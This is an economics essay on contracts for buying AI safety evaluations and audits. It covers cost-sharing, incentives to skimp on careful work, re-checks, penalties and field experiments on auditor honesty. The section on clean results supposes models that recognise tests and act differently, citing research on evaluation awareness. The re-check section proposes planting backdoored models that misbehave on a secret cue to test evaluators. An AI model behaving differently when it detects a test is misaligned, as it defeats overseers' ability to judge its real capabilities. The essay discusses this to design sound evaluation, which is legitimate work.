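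Repeat purchases are likely, since audits will be annual and developers keep releasing models. The first supplier will often have an advantage in the next round because it already has the test tools and knows the developer's systems. A schedule of declining prices would pass some of the resulting savings on to the buyer without giving the supplier a reason to hide them. But the next model may need a different evaluation, and prices set in advance could then be far too low. The schedule should therefore cover a defined package of tests, with any new tests priced separately.

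Bidding and repeated purchases work only if evaluators have access to the model, and often to the company, which only the developer can grant. If four evaluators are capable of the work, the developer can reduce the field to a single bidder by giving access to only one. It can also decide who wins a tender that somebody else is paying for. If it gives one evaluator free tokens and staff time worth 40, that evaluator can underbid a rival whose costs are 30 lower before counting this help. A foundation or regulator that wants competitive bids would need the developer to agree in writing, before the tender opens, to give the same access to whichever supplier wins. Without that agreement, bidders will raise their prices to cover the risk of getting less access, and the buyer will not be able to tell whether a high bid reflects that risk or high costs.

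## When nobody can check the quality of the evaluation or audit

The calculations so far have assumed that the supplier does the job well. The main objection to adjustable outcome prices is that nothing in P = F + bC gives the supplier a reason to do so. A low bid may come from an efficient supplier or from one that plans to do less work.

### The argument, premise by premise

The objection rests on three premises. First, a payment can depend only on verifiable facts, which for an unverified deliverable are whether the supplier handed over a report in the agreed form and how much it spent. Second, a careless report can meet the agreed form as well as a careful one. Third, careful work costs the supplier money and also imposes burdens that its accounts don't show, such as tedium or keeping its best researcher away from a project she prefers.

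Suppose careful testing adds s to the observed cost and a further burden h that nobody can bill. A supplier that skips it spends s less and receives bs less, so it gains

(1 − b)s + h

If careful testing costs 60 (in thousands of dollars, as before) and h is zero, a supplier on a fixed price gains 60 by skimping. With b at 0.5 it gains 30, and under full reimbursement it gains nothing and is indifferent. If h is positive, it gains by skimping even under full reimbursement. The gain is never negative for any b between 0 and 1, so no share in that range makes careful testing more profitable than skimping. A share above 1 would reward cost padding as much as careful testing.

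Full reimbursement can fail even when h is zero. If the contract caps total spending, the supplier can skip careful testing that would cost 60 and spend the money on a general-purpose tool it will use for other clients, without changing the observed cost.

Suppliers may still be careful, even though the price does not stop them from being careless. Many evaluators would dislike putting their names to poor work, and b determines how much money they give up by refusing to. Suppose a supplier would forgo 20 to avoid sending out a careless report. It then tests carefully as long as (1 − b) × 60 is no more than 20, which requires b to be at least two-thirds. If the accounts are honest, raising b to two-thirds adds little to the expected payment, which is 338.9, compared with 337.5 at the share of 0.5 that was best when quality was not in doubt.

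A share of two-thirds costs the buyer much more if the supplier also pads. In the earlier example with padding, the best share was 0.25, with an expected payment of 341.8. A share of two-thirds raises the expected payment to 359.1, which is more than a fixed price of 350. The buyer has to choose between a low share b, which limits waste, and a high one, which limits the temptation to skimp.

Letting suppliers choose between a fixed price of 250 and full reimbursement did well when quality was assured. It has a further drawback when nobody can check quality, because low-cost suppliers choose the fixed price and so keep every dollar they save by skimping.

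### Why a clean result proves so little

Dangerous-capability evaluations fit the second premise unusually well. A report of no dangerous capability can mean that the model is safe, that the evaluator's attempts to elicit its capabilities were weak, or that the model recognised the test and behaved differently from how it would in use.

Elicitation makes a large difference, as AISI's cyber tests with different token limits showed. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of workplace productivity, provides similar evidence. One AI model repaired software faults while a second model, playing an employee, decided when the work was finished. On hard repairs, the first model succeeded 43.6% of the time when the employee was told to keep asking for more, and 26.9% when it was told to get a correct fix as cheaply as possible. The comparison covers only 13 tasks, including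 easy ones, and the uncertainty interval for the gap reaches zero. Still, an evaluator that stopped early would have reported a weaker model, possibly without stating anything false.

Test recognition is harder to rule out, because a deliberate failure can look like a genuine one in the logs. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would correctly identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a simple human baseline. The result shows that models from 2025 could often recognise a test, but not that they acted on it.

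A positive finding is easier to prove than a clean result because the evaluator can demonstrate the capability again. Suppose 20% of the models a buyer sends for testing have a dangerous capability. A careful evaluation finds it in 90% of those models, and a careless one finds it in 50%.

| | Careful evaluation | Careless evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports that are clean | 82% | 90% |
| Chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous | 2.4% | 11.1% |

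The careless report leaves more than four times as much risk as the careful one, but the buyer reads the same conclusion in both. Even a long record doesn't help much, because the buyer would need about a hundred evaluations to distinguish a supplier with 82% clean reports from one with 90% with ordinary statistical confidence.

Compliance audits are probably somewhat easier to check. An auditor can list the records it sampled and the staff it interviewed, and another auditor could look at the same records. But the buyer still has to judge whether the sample was large enough, and whether the auditor chose it to find problems or to avoid them.

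### Rewarding the part that can be measured

A supplier has limited attention, so a reward for one task can draw effort away from another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of this problem. In one of its examples, schools pay teachers by test scores, and teachers may then spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

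Holmstrom and Milgrom's central result concerns a contractor who divides attention between a task the client can measure, such as finishing on time, and one nobody can measure, such as taking care over details. The contractor's burden depends only on total attention, and the contractor will do some work for its own sake. The job is worthless to the client if the unmeasured task gets no attention. They show that the client should then pay a flat sum with no bonus for the measured task, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

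The proof is short. With flat pay, the contractor does as much work as it is happy to do and doesn't care how that work is divided between punctuality and detail, so it follows the client's wishes. With any bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on punctuality earns more than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor attends only to punctuality and the job loses its value. A penalty for punctuality would shift all its attention to detail and reduce the total.

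When this result is applied to procurement, the equivalent of a flat wage in an evaluation contract is full reimbursement plus a set fee. A fixed price can be mistaken for a flat wage, but it fully rewards saving money, which is the measured task.

When the two tasks compete less completely for attention, some reward for the measured one is worthwhile. For a supplier that is indifferent to risk, a version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is

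reward for measured task = B₁ − B₂ × D

B₁ is the value to the buyer of a little more of the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more of the unmeasured one. D is how much unmeasured work the supplier drops for each extra unit of measured work. In an evaluation contract the reward is 1 − b, and B₁ is 1 because a dollar saved is worth a dollar. If each dollar of savings displaces 0.3 units of care, and a unit of care is worth 2 to the buyer, the reward should be 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, so b should be 0.6. If it displaces 0.5 units, b should be 1. This calculation leaves out information rent, and no buyer of evaluations knows D, but b should clearly be higher when savings displace more care.

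Holmstrom and Milgrom use the theory to explain why home-remodelling contracts rarely penalise delay while commercial building contracts often do. Commercial work is more standard and buyers can monitor its quality, so rewarding speed does less harm. The same reasoning supports a lower b for re-running a developer's tests than for an open-ended search for dangerous capabilities.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure to different people. A buyer could pay one supplier a fixed price for a standard set of test runs, and pay another for its time to look for ways around the model's refusals. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that employers should restrict outside work most when they cannot measure the work done for them, because outside work competes for the same attention. A buyer could follow that advice by reimbursing the costs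 of an evaluation team that works full time on its model.

Laffont and Tirole (1991) reach a similar view of cost incentives in *Provision of quality and power of incentive schemes in regulated industries*, which distinguishes goods whose quality buyers can inspect before buying from goods whose quality they learn only through use. For the second group, current sales don't reflect quality, so the cost-reimbursement rule has to both save money and maintain quality, and these aims conflict. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite this work as showing that concern for quality helps to explain cost-plus contracts. If buyers can inspect quality beforehand, suppliers can be rewarded for it directly through sales, and the effect on b depends on whether quality and quantity are substitutes or complements.

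An evaluation is harder to buy than either of those goods because the buyer may never learn its quality. The supplier then has less reason to fear losing future sales, so the contract has to rely more on the cost rule to encourage quality.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, model a contractor who can cut costs in ways that harm quality, and that the contract cannot forbid because nobody could describe them in advance. A private contractor keeps the savings and ignores the harm, so it cuts costs too much. A public employee has weaker reasons both to cut costs and to improve quality.

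Raising the share b discourages harmless savings as well as harmful ones. Suppose an evaluator can save 30 either by negotiating cheaper computing time or by replacing expert graders with an automated grader that misses subtle successes. Each change takes managers' time worth 5. The evaluator will make either change if (1 − b) × 30 exceeds 5, which is true when b is below about 0.83. If the buyer raises b enough to prevent the switch to automated grading, the evaluator will also have no reason to negotiate cheaper computing time.

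Hart and colleagues conclude that the case for doing work in-house is stronger when cost cuts do great damage to quality and weaker when new ideas for improving quality matter a lot. Both considerations apply to AI evaluation. Cost cuts could leave a dangerous capability undetected, but the methods are young and outside evaluators may invent better ones. A government institute with its own testers avoids the damaging cuts but risks missing out on better methods.

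### Auctions that choose the wrong supplier

Some suppliers may be cheap because they lack the people or methods for careful work, rather than because they choose not to do it. *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms* (Manelli and Vincent, 1995) examines buyers who cannot see quality when better suppliers also have higher costs. An auction picks the cheapest bidder, so it tends to pick the worst. In some cases the buyer does better by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer to one supplier, then to another if the first refuses.

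The running example shows why. Suppose low-cost suppliers, with a full cost of 250, always do careless evaluations worth 300 to the buyer, and high-cost suppliers, with a full cost of 350, always do careful ones worth 600. The buyer can't tell the two types of supplier apart and runs the same reverse auction as before, with a reserve price of 350.

| Bidders | Chance that the winner is careful | Expected price | Expected value minus price |
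|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chosen by lot | 1/2 | 350 | 100 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 325 | 50 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 300 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 281.3 | 37.5 |

Picking a supplier at random and paying it 350 gives the buyer more than any of these auctions. Adding a second bidder saves the buyer 25 but halves the chance of a careful evaluation. The buyer loses more than it saves whenever careful work is worth over 100 more than careless work, which is also when careful work is worth its extra cost.

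How competition affects quality depends on the link between cost and quality. If some evaluators have low costs because they already own good test tools, competition may select the better supplier. The buyer could also limit the tender to evaluators whose past work experts respect. For a new kind of evaluation, there may be no past work to judge, so the case for inviting as many bids as possible is weaker than when only price matters.

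### Too little work, too much work and false bills

Besides the overtreatment (needless work) and overcharging (false billing) described earlier, economists who study credence goods recognise undertreatment, in which the expert does too little to solve the customer's problem. The table shows how each of the three relates to b. As before, v is what a dollar of needless spending is worth to the supplier, q is the chance of being caught, and k is the penalty per false dollar.

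| Failure | Example in an AI evaluation | Supplier's gain per dollar | Worst at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | Stopping before the model has shown what it can do | 1 − b | b = 0 |
| Overtreatment | Running samples that cannot change the finding | v − (1 − b) | b = 1 |
| Overcharging | Billing for hours nobody worked | b − q × k | b = 1 |

No share removes all three problems. A fixed price does not fully prevent overcharging if the contract has several grades of service, because a supplier could do the basic test and charge for the extensive one.

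Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested remedies for these failures in a laboratory experiment with 936 students. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to need a cheap treatment, which cost the seller 2 points, or an expensive one, which cost 6. The buyer gained 10 points if the treatment was sufficient and nothing if it was not. The seller posted a price for each treatment, and the buyer decided whether to trade without knowing which one was needed. The seller then learned which was needed and chose which treatment to provide and which price to charge. A player who did not trade received 1.6 points. Each group of four buyers and four sellers played 16 rounds.

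Dulleck and colleagues varied four conditions, giving 16 combinations. Under liability, the seller had to provide a treatment good enough to solve the problem. Under verifiability, the seller had to charge for the treatment it provided but could still provide the wrong one. This meaning of verifiability is narrower than the legal sense of "verifiable" used so far, and closer to what a perfect audit of the accounts would achieve. The other two conditions were whether buyers could recognise sellers they had met before and whether buyers could choose among sellers.

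In theory, either liability or honest billing should be enough. Under honest billing, a seller could charge 6 for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one, making a profit of 4 on each. The seller would then have no reason to cheat, which would attract buyers. Without either rule, trade should stop.

| No reputation or competition | Neither rule | Honest billing only | Liability only | Both rules |
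|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Undertreatment when the expensive treatment was needed | 53% | 60% | ruled out | ruled out |
| Overcharging | 88% | ruled out | 75% | ruled out |

Liability raised the gains from trade more than fourfold, while honest billing had no measurable effect. Only about 4% of the price pairs sellers posted would have kept them honest by giving equal profits on both treatments. The most common pair, 6 and 8, earned a seller 4 points on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one. Without liability, buyers earned less on average than if they had refused to trade. Liability also raised the average price buyers paid from 7.1 points to 7.8.

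For a buyer of evaluations, the comparison between the two rules matters most. Checking every hour and token in the supplier's bill is a way to enforce honest billing. It protects the buyer from paying for work nobody did, but the experiment gives little reason to hope that it will also make the work sufficient.

The experiment does not show that liability would work as well for AI evaluations. The computer prevented sellers from undertreating, so nobody had to prove a breach or collect damages. Dulleck and colleagues point out that real liability needs an outcome that a court can verify. Their buyers also learned after each round whether the treatment had worked. They mention another type of credence good, such as tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods, where customers know what they want but cannot tell even afterwards whether they got it. An evaluation with a clean result is closer to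 the tuna, so its buyers are in a weaker position than the students were. Penalties and re-checks are attempts to create something like liability when the outcome stays hidden.

### A simulation of payment by verified value

The October 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues also compares billing for tokens, which resembles full reimbursement, with payment for results that pass a check. Their proposed contract, OutcomeShare, gives the employee and the AI provider a share of the value of each correct piece of work. It fines the employee for approving a defective one, and the expected fine equals the damage.

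They calculated which finished pieces of software work an employee would deliver under each payment rule. The employee gets an imperfect signal of whether each piece is correct and submits it only if the expected bonus is at least as large as the expected fine. In the version that was best for the firm, the bonus is 40% of the value and a defect does damage equal to the full value, so the employee submits work that is at least 71% likely to be correct.

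| Way of working and payment rule | Correct deliveries per week | Defective deliveries per week |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy token use, token billing | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Economical token use, token billing | 38.3 | 61.3 |
| Economical token use, OutcomeShare | 19.4 | 2.9 |

The last two rows use the same finished work. Under OutcomeShare, the defective share of deliveries falls from about 62% to 13%, but the employee also withholds about half of the correct work. With a lower bonus of 10%, the employee submits only work it is at least 91% sure of, and delivers 8.0 correct and 0.4 defective pieces a week.

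These figures were calculated for simulated employees, played by AI models that were told to use tokens heavily or economically, so the results do not show that a payment rule would make people behave either way. The firm's estimated profit of $275 a week has an interval from a loss of $1,176 to a gain of $2,161. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues told the employee model that it would be fined for approving defects. Defective deliveries fell from 15.5% of tasks to 2.9%, but the model approved only 15.3% of the work, down from 52.0%. The instructions also asked the model to verify the work, and no money was deducted.

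The simulation's biggest limit here is that every task had tests that could show whether the work was correct. It therefore supports payment by result where a buyer can establish the result, but a buyer usually has no such test for a clean capability evaluation. Xu and colleagues also assume that the employee's own signal of whether the work is correct is 80% accurate. If the signal were worthless, the employee would know only that about 38% of the work is correct on average, which is below the 71% needed to justify submitting it, and would submit nothing.

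### When professional pride and future business are enough

Some suppliers do careful work even when nobody can enforce it. In the experiment, with no rule against cheating, no reputation and no competition, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that moral norms, guilt or concern for the buyer may explain this. People who join a nonprofit to reduce the risks from AI probably care more about the result than students playing for about 14 euros.

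This reply is weaker the more the supplier gains by skimping, which is another reason to favour a high b. That gain is largest when the price is fixed and careful work costs much more than careless work. Motivated suppliers may also lack the necessary skill, and an auction may gradually remove them if their care makes them more expensive. A buyer can rely on professional pride more safely when it chooses suppliers for their record and pays most of their costs.

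Future business gives even a selfish supplier a reason to be careful. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) studies agreements that no court enforces and that the parties keep only because they want to go on trading. The value each party places on the relationship limits what it can promise. When the buyer judges performance subjectively, the best agreement ends the relationship after poor performance.

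For an evaluator that would otherwise skimp, a simple version of the condition is

(1 − b)s + h − m ≤ d × R × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

The left side is the gain from skimping, less m, the amount the supplier would forgo to avoid careless work. On the right, R is the supplier's yearly profit from the buyer, d is how much carelessness raises the chance of losing the buyer's business, and δ is the value today of a dollar earned next year. If δ is 0.8, losing the business costs the supplier four years' profit.

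Suppose the price is fixed, skimping saves the supplier 60, and h and m are zero. A supplier with a yearly profit of 50 would lose 200 if it lost the buyer's future business, so the threat of dismissal works if skimping raises the chance of dismissal by at least 30 percentage points. With a profit of 25, the average for the winner of the earlier four-bidder auction, skimping must raise that chance by at least 60 points. The threat doesn't deter a supplier that only breaks even, because it has no profit to lose. Competition lowers the buyer's price partly by removing the profit that would have made future business worth protecting, so the information rent that looked like waste under a fixed price may help deter skimping here.

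The main difficulty is d. In the earlier example, a careless evaluation wrongly clears a model 10% of the time and a careful one 2% of the time. If half of those mistakes are discovered and the buyer drops the supplier each time, carelessness raises the chance of dismissal by only 4 points. The supplier would then need a yearly profit of at least 375 to be deterred from carelessness, which is more than the fixed price of 350. With b at 0.75, the necessary profit falls to about 94, which is still large. If the supplier would also give up 15 or more to avoid careless work, no profit is needed to deter it.

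Reputation had mixed effects in the experiment. Without liability or honest billing, letting buyers recognise sellers raised trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment hardly changed, at 56% compared with 53% without reputation. Adding competition to reputation raised trade to 85%, but the market achieved only 14% of the possible gains. Dulleck and colleagues think buyers may have become too trusting. Combining honest billing, reputation and competition gave the best result without liability, at 46% of the possible gains.

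In the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, buyers knew only their own history with each seller. AI evaluators work in a small field where funders, developers and other researchers share information, so an evaluator could lose several clients at once after a public mistake. Dulleck and colleagues contrast their findings with earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which buyers always discovered cheating and reputation had large effects. Reputation should therefore work better for a confirmation job that others can easily repeat, or for annual audits of the same controls, than for a single open-ended search that finds nothing.

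It also matters whose opinion the evaluator fears. In the example, careful work finds a dangerous capability in 18% of models and careless work finds one in 10%. If a developer drops its evaluator after half of these unwelcome findings, being careful raises the chance of dismissal by 4 percentage points. This offsets the 4 points by which carelessness raised it, so the prospect of future business gives the evaluator no reason to be careful.

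## Paying on partial checks, and keeping the checker independent

If reputation and future business are too weak to keep an evaluator careful, the buyer can re-check some of its work and take money back if the work is careless. The buyer doesn't have to check everything, because an evaluator that can't predict which jobs the buyer will re-check has to consider the risk on all of them.

### How strong a re-check has to be

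Suppose a supplier can save S by skimping on careful testing. With a reimbursed share of b, it keeps (1 − b)S. From here on, q is the chance that the buyer orders a re-check, d is the chance that the re-check exposes careless work, and L is what the supplier then loses. Leaving aside professional pride, future business and burdens that never reach the accounts, care pays when

q × d × L ≥ (1 − b)S

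With S = 150 (in thousands of dollars, as before), skimping earns the supplier 75 under the half-share contract from the running example, which pays 187.5 + 0.5C. If the buyer re-checks one job in five and exposes half of the careless ones it re-checks, it catches a careless supplier 10% of the time, so the penalty L must be at least 750. A high-cost supplier's entire payment is only 362.5, and a small nonprofit may have little else to lose. If the buyer re-checks half of all jobs and exposes 80% of the careless ones it re-checks, the necessary penalty falls to 187.5, which the buyer could recover from the payment.

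These figures assume that the supplier reports spending 150 less. If it bills for the unspent 150 anyway, its payment stays the same, so it gains the full 150 and the necessary penalty doubles.

| Jobs re-checked | Careless work exposed | Penalty needed, honest accounts | Penalty needed, unspent 150 billed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 750 | 1,500 |
| 50% | 80% | 187.5 | 375 |
| 100% | 80% | 93.75 | 187.5 |

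In the middle row, 375 is again more than the supplier's whole payment. The reimbursed share, b, doesn't affect the last column, because a supplier that bills for money it never spent gains S whatever b is. A high b therefore discourages skimping only if the buyer can trust the accounts. If accountants would catch the false bill, the supplier's gain drops back to 75, so checking the invoices makes a weak check on quality more effective.

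### Wrongful penalties and the cost of checking

A re-check can also condemn careful work. If it does so with probability f, carelessness raises the chance of a penalty only by q × (d − f), and the condition becomes

q × (d − f) × L ≥ (1 − b)S

With q at 0.5, d at 0.8 and honest accounts, an f of 0.1 raises the necessary penalty from 187.5 to 214. A careful supplier loses about 11 per job on average, which the buyer has to add to the price. If f is 0.4, the necessary penalty rises to 375 and the average loss to 75. A small organisation would want more than the average loss as compensation, since one wrongful penalty could close it.

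Wrongful penalties are a real danger in AI evaluation because two careful teams can get different results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe some of the causes in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing leading developers. A provider may switch to a weaker version of a model when its servers are overloaded, without telling the evaluator, or update the model halfway through the tests. Small differences in how teams set up a published test can also change the result substantially. A fair re-check needs the same model version, the same settings and an agreed margin for random variation.

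The buyer also has to pay for the re-checks. Suppose each one costs 100, exposes 80% of careless work and never faults careful work, and the buyer can take back the whole payment. Under a fixed price of 350, the buyer must re-check 54% of jobs to deter skimping, which costs about 54 per job on average. Under the half-share contract, if suppliers report their spending honestly, re-checking 40% of jobs deters both types of supplier and costs about 40. That saves 14 per job, slightly more than the 12.5 that the half-share contract takes off the expected payment. So cost sharing may save the buyer as much on re-checks as on the price. But if suppliers would bill for money they didn't spend, the buyer has to re-check 60% of jobs under the half-share contract, and re-checking costs less under the fixed price.

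In this example, careful testing costs 150 more than careless testing, and re-checks add another 40. The arrangement therefore makes sense only if a careful report is worth roughly 190 more than a careless one.

### What the buyer can re-check

The cheapest method is to repeat a random sample of the supplier's tests. If a supplier invented or botched 100 of 500 results, ten tests drawn at random have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. AISI's simulated network attacks cost $85 per attempt, so repeating ten would cost less than $1,000. However, repeating tests shows only whether the supplier ran the tests it reported and scored them properly, not whether it failed to try a promising way around the model's refusals.

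Planted faults test how hard the supplier looked. A developer could train a copy of its model to have a particular dangerous skill, or to misbehave on a secret cue, and include it among the models it sends for testing. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a careful evaluator finds 90% of real capabilities and a careless one finds 50%, and that each finds planted faults at the same rate, independently of one another. If the buyer plants five faults and requires the evaluator to find at least four, a careful evaluator fails 8% of the time and a careless one 81% of the time. The buyer learns more from these five faults than from dozens of ordinary reports, because it knows the right answers. If every job includes five planted faults, a penalty of about 103 is enough under the half-share contract with honest accounts.

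The planted faults have to resemble real ones. Otherwise, an evaluator may learn to recognise doctored models, or become good at finding only the kinds of fault that developers like to plant. The buyer also needs the developer's help to plant the faults, and a developer that wants a favourable report could warn the evaluator about them. In a compliance audit, the planted fault would be a missing approval or an altered log, and somebody must record the change and reverse it afterwards so that it doesn't mislead anyone else.

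A second evaluator can start again from the original question and choose its own methods. If it demonstrates a capability that the first evaluator missed, there is little to dispute. If it also finds nothing, the buyer learns less, especially when both teams use similar methods. A second evaluation is also the most expensive check. At 350 per evaluation, repeating 40% of jobs costs an average of 140 per job. The second evaluator is also tempted to skimp, but the buyer can reduce that temptation by paying a bonus for any missed capability it demonstrates.

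The buyer can also hold back part of the fee until later evidence arrives, such as an incident, a discovery by outside researchers or a new round of tests. This makes a penalty easier to collect, since the supplier never has to return money it has spent. Construction clients often keep 5 or 10% of a payment until defects would have appeared, but 10% of 362.5 is about 36, far below the 187.5 needed in the earlier case. Holding back 187.5 for a year would cost a supplier that borrows at 10% about 19 in interest, and some nonprofits could not borrow the money at all.

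Later evidence is also harder to interpret, because a team that finds a capability a year after the evaluation may have used a technique nobody knew before. Payment under the contract should therefore depend on whether the evaluator followed the methods that careful teams used at the time of the evaluation. A trustee should hold the money so that the buyer gains nothing by finding fault.

### Recent models of paying on a noisy test

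Economists and computer scientists have recently designed similar contracts for AI services. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) considers a customer who wants text from a provider's best model but cannot see whether the provider used a cheaper one. The customer does not know the provider's costs, only an upper limit, K, on how much more the best model costs to run than the cheapest. The customer scores the text with an automated test and pays according to the score.

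With a pass/fail test, let FP be the highest chance that text from any of the inferior models passes, and FN the chance that good text fails. The smallest payment for a pass that guarantees use of the best model is

K ÷ (1 − FP − FN)

If careful work costs at most 150 more than careless work, and the test passes 20% of careless work and fails 10% of careful work, the payment must be 150 ÷ (0.9 − 0.2) = 214. A careful supplier receives it 90% of the time, so the buyer pays 193 on average for care that costs at most 150. The formula matches the re-check condition for a fixed price when the buyer checks every job, except that the buyer pays for a pass instead of penalizing a failure.

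Saig and colleagues calculated payments from the published scores of three sizes of the Llama 2 and CodeLlama models. On two sets of programming problems, not knowing the provider's exact costs raised the necessary payment by just under 15%. On a conversation test scored by GPT-4, this uncertainty raised the lowest expected payment by 15%. The easier programming problems required higher payments than the harder ones because the models' pass rates on them were closer together, which made the models harder to tell apart.

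A buyer of human evaluations could probably set a reasonable limit on the extra cost of care, so that assumption fits this setting fairly well. But the contract also requires the buyer to know how often careful and careless work pass the test. The programming benchmarks contained 974 and 164 problems, whereas a buyer of safety evaluations may have only a handful of reports and no agreement about which were careful. Planting faults may be the most practical way to collect the missing data.

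*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) adds a choice for the buyer, who first sees a cheap, rough signal, such as the length of an answer, and then decides whether to pay for a better test. The contract states in advance which signals lead to the better test and what the supplier earns in each case. As in the 2024 model, the buyer knows how likely each result is for every model the supplier might use, and payments cannot be negative.

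One experiment used data on 805 prompts and assumed that the provider could choose among three OpenAI models. Under the best contract, the buyer inspected answers of 250 characters or fewer and paid $0.47 if human judges preferred the answer to a reference text. The buyer paid $0.03 for longer answers without inspecting them. The buyer's calculated gain was 14% higher than under the best contract without selective inspection, assuming that an answer better than the reference was worth $2.

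In a second experiment, on software repair, the buyer ran two tests and could then run eight more. When the extra tests were cheap, the best contract had the buyer run them on work that had passed both of the first two. As they became more expensive, the buyer switched to running them on work that had failed both, and eventually ran no extra tests. So investigating only suspicious work is not always best.

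Inspection can also cost as much as the buyer stands to gain. In one of their examples, good work costs the supplier 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, the first signal reveals nothing, and an inspection costs 1. The buyer has to pay 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection, so it gains nothing from a job that would be worth doing if it could trust the supplier.

If a buyer inspects at random and can commit to an inspection rate, there is no best contract. The buyer can always halve the rate and double the reward for passing an inspection, which keeps the supplier's incentive unchanged and halves the inspection cost. Saig and colleagues restore a best contract by assuming either that the buyer cannot commit to a rate or that an inspection can never raise the payment. Limited liability has much the same effect in the re-check condition, because the buyer cannot keep lowering q once L reaches the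 supplier's whole payment.

*Clause for Concern*, an earlier paper by the same five researchers (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues), contains much the same model and results, framed as a contract with a second opinion, so it should not count as separate support. Both papers show that computers can find the best contract when the supplier has few options, but that the general problem is intractable. The 2026 version shows that computers can also find it when the two test results are independent and the buyer wants the most expensive model. The best contract then needs to pay for no more than one combination of results. This would make a small evaluator's whole income depend on one outcome, and the analysis assumes that suppliers don't mind such risks.

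The idea of a cheap first check carries over to human evaluators better than the exact contracts do. Those contracts need probabilities that the buyer is unlikely to know, because a human team can cut corners in many more ways than a provider choosing among three models. Observed cost is one possible signal. In the running example, careful suppliers spend 250 or 350 under the half-share contract, while suppliers that skimp by 150 and report honestly spend 100 or 200. Re-checking every job that cost less than 240 would catch these skimpers without re-checking the careful suppliers. But a high-cost supplier that knew the threshold could avoid a re-check by skimping by only 110, and a dishonest one could bill for more than it spent, so the buyer should keep some re-checks random.

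Repeated checks raise a further problem if the buyer can leave at any time. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, show that paying for each successful task can fail if the buyer stops after the first success. The provider then receives one payment however long it takes, and may prefer a cheaper model that needs more attempts. In their data, one model succeeds 61% of the time and costs 3.4 times as much as another that succeeds 50% of the time. A bonus for a perfect record fails if the buyer leaves after the first failure, because the record is then never perfect. An annual evaluation contract with a bonus for passing every re-check would have the same weakness if the developer could cancel after the first bad result. Velasevic and colleagues instead base the payment on how strongly the whole record indicates good work rather than bad, so the provider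 has an incentive to do good work no matter when the buyer stops. Their main result compares only two courses of action and again requires known probabilities.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Field evidence on re-checks comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes two years of work with the state regulator. Since 1996 a court order had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. The plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

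The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to audits of this class. A random 233 of them entered a new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool, funded for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
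- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate but not which visits the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

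Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system, so that the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. The researchers did not give these results to the regulator or use them to set pay. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors' readings clustered just below the limit.

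| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Reported pollution rose by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported more honestly under the new system, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

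Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with the reductions concentrated among the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues note that the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for these plants. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the sample, so an honest report could be expensive for a plant.

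The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could still offer a well-paid auditor a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements. Back-checks would achieve little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win customers. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the work. Their evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting in the second year is not experimental.

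A comparison with the re-check condition suggests that the explicit payments alone cannot explain the results. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who switched from taking no measurements to taking them all would spend about 26,000 rupees more. The gap between the highest and lowest accuracy pay was only 17,500 rupees, so an auditor interested only in that year's pay would still have skipped the work, even if back-checks were certain to expose it. In the first year there was no stated penalty. Auditors may have feared losing their licence or their place in the scheme, or some may have been willing to report honestly once plants no longer chose their auditors.

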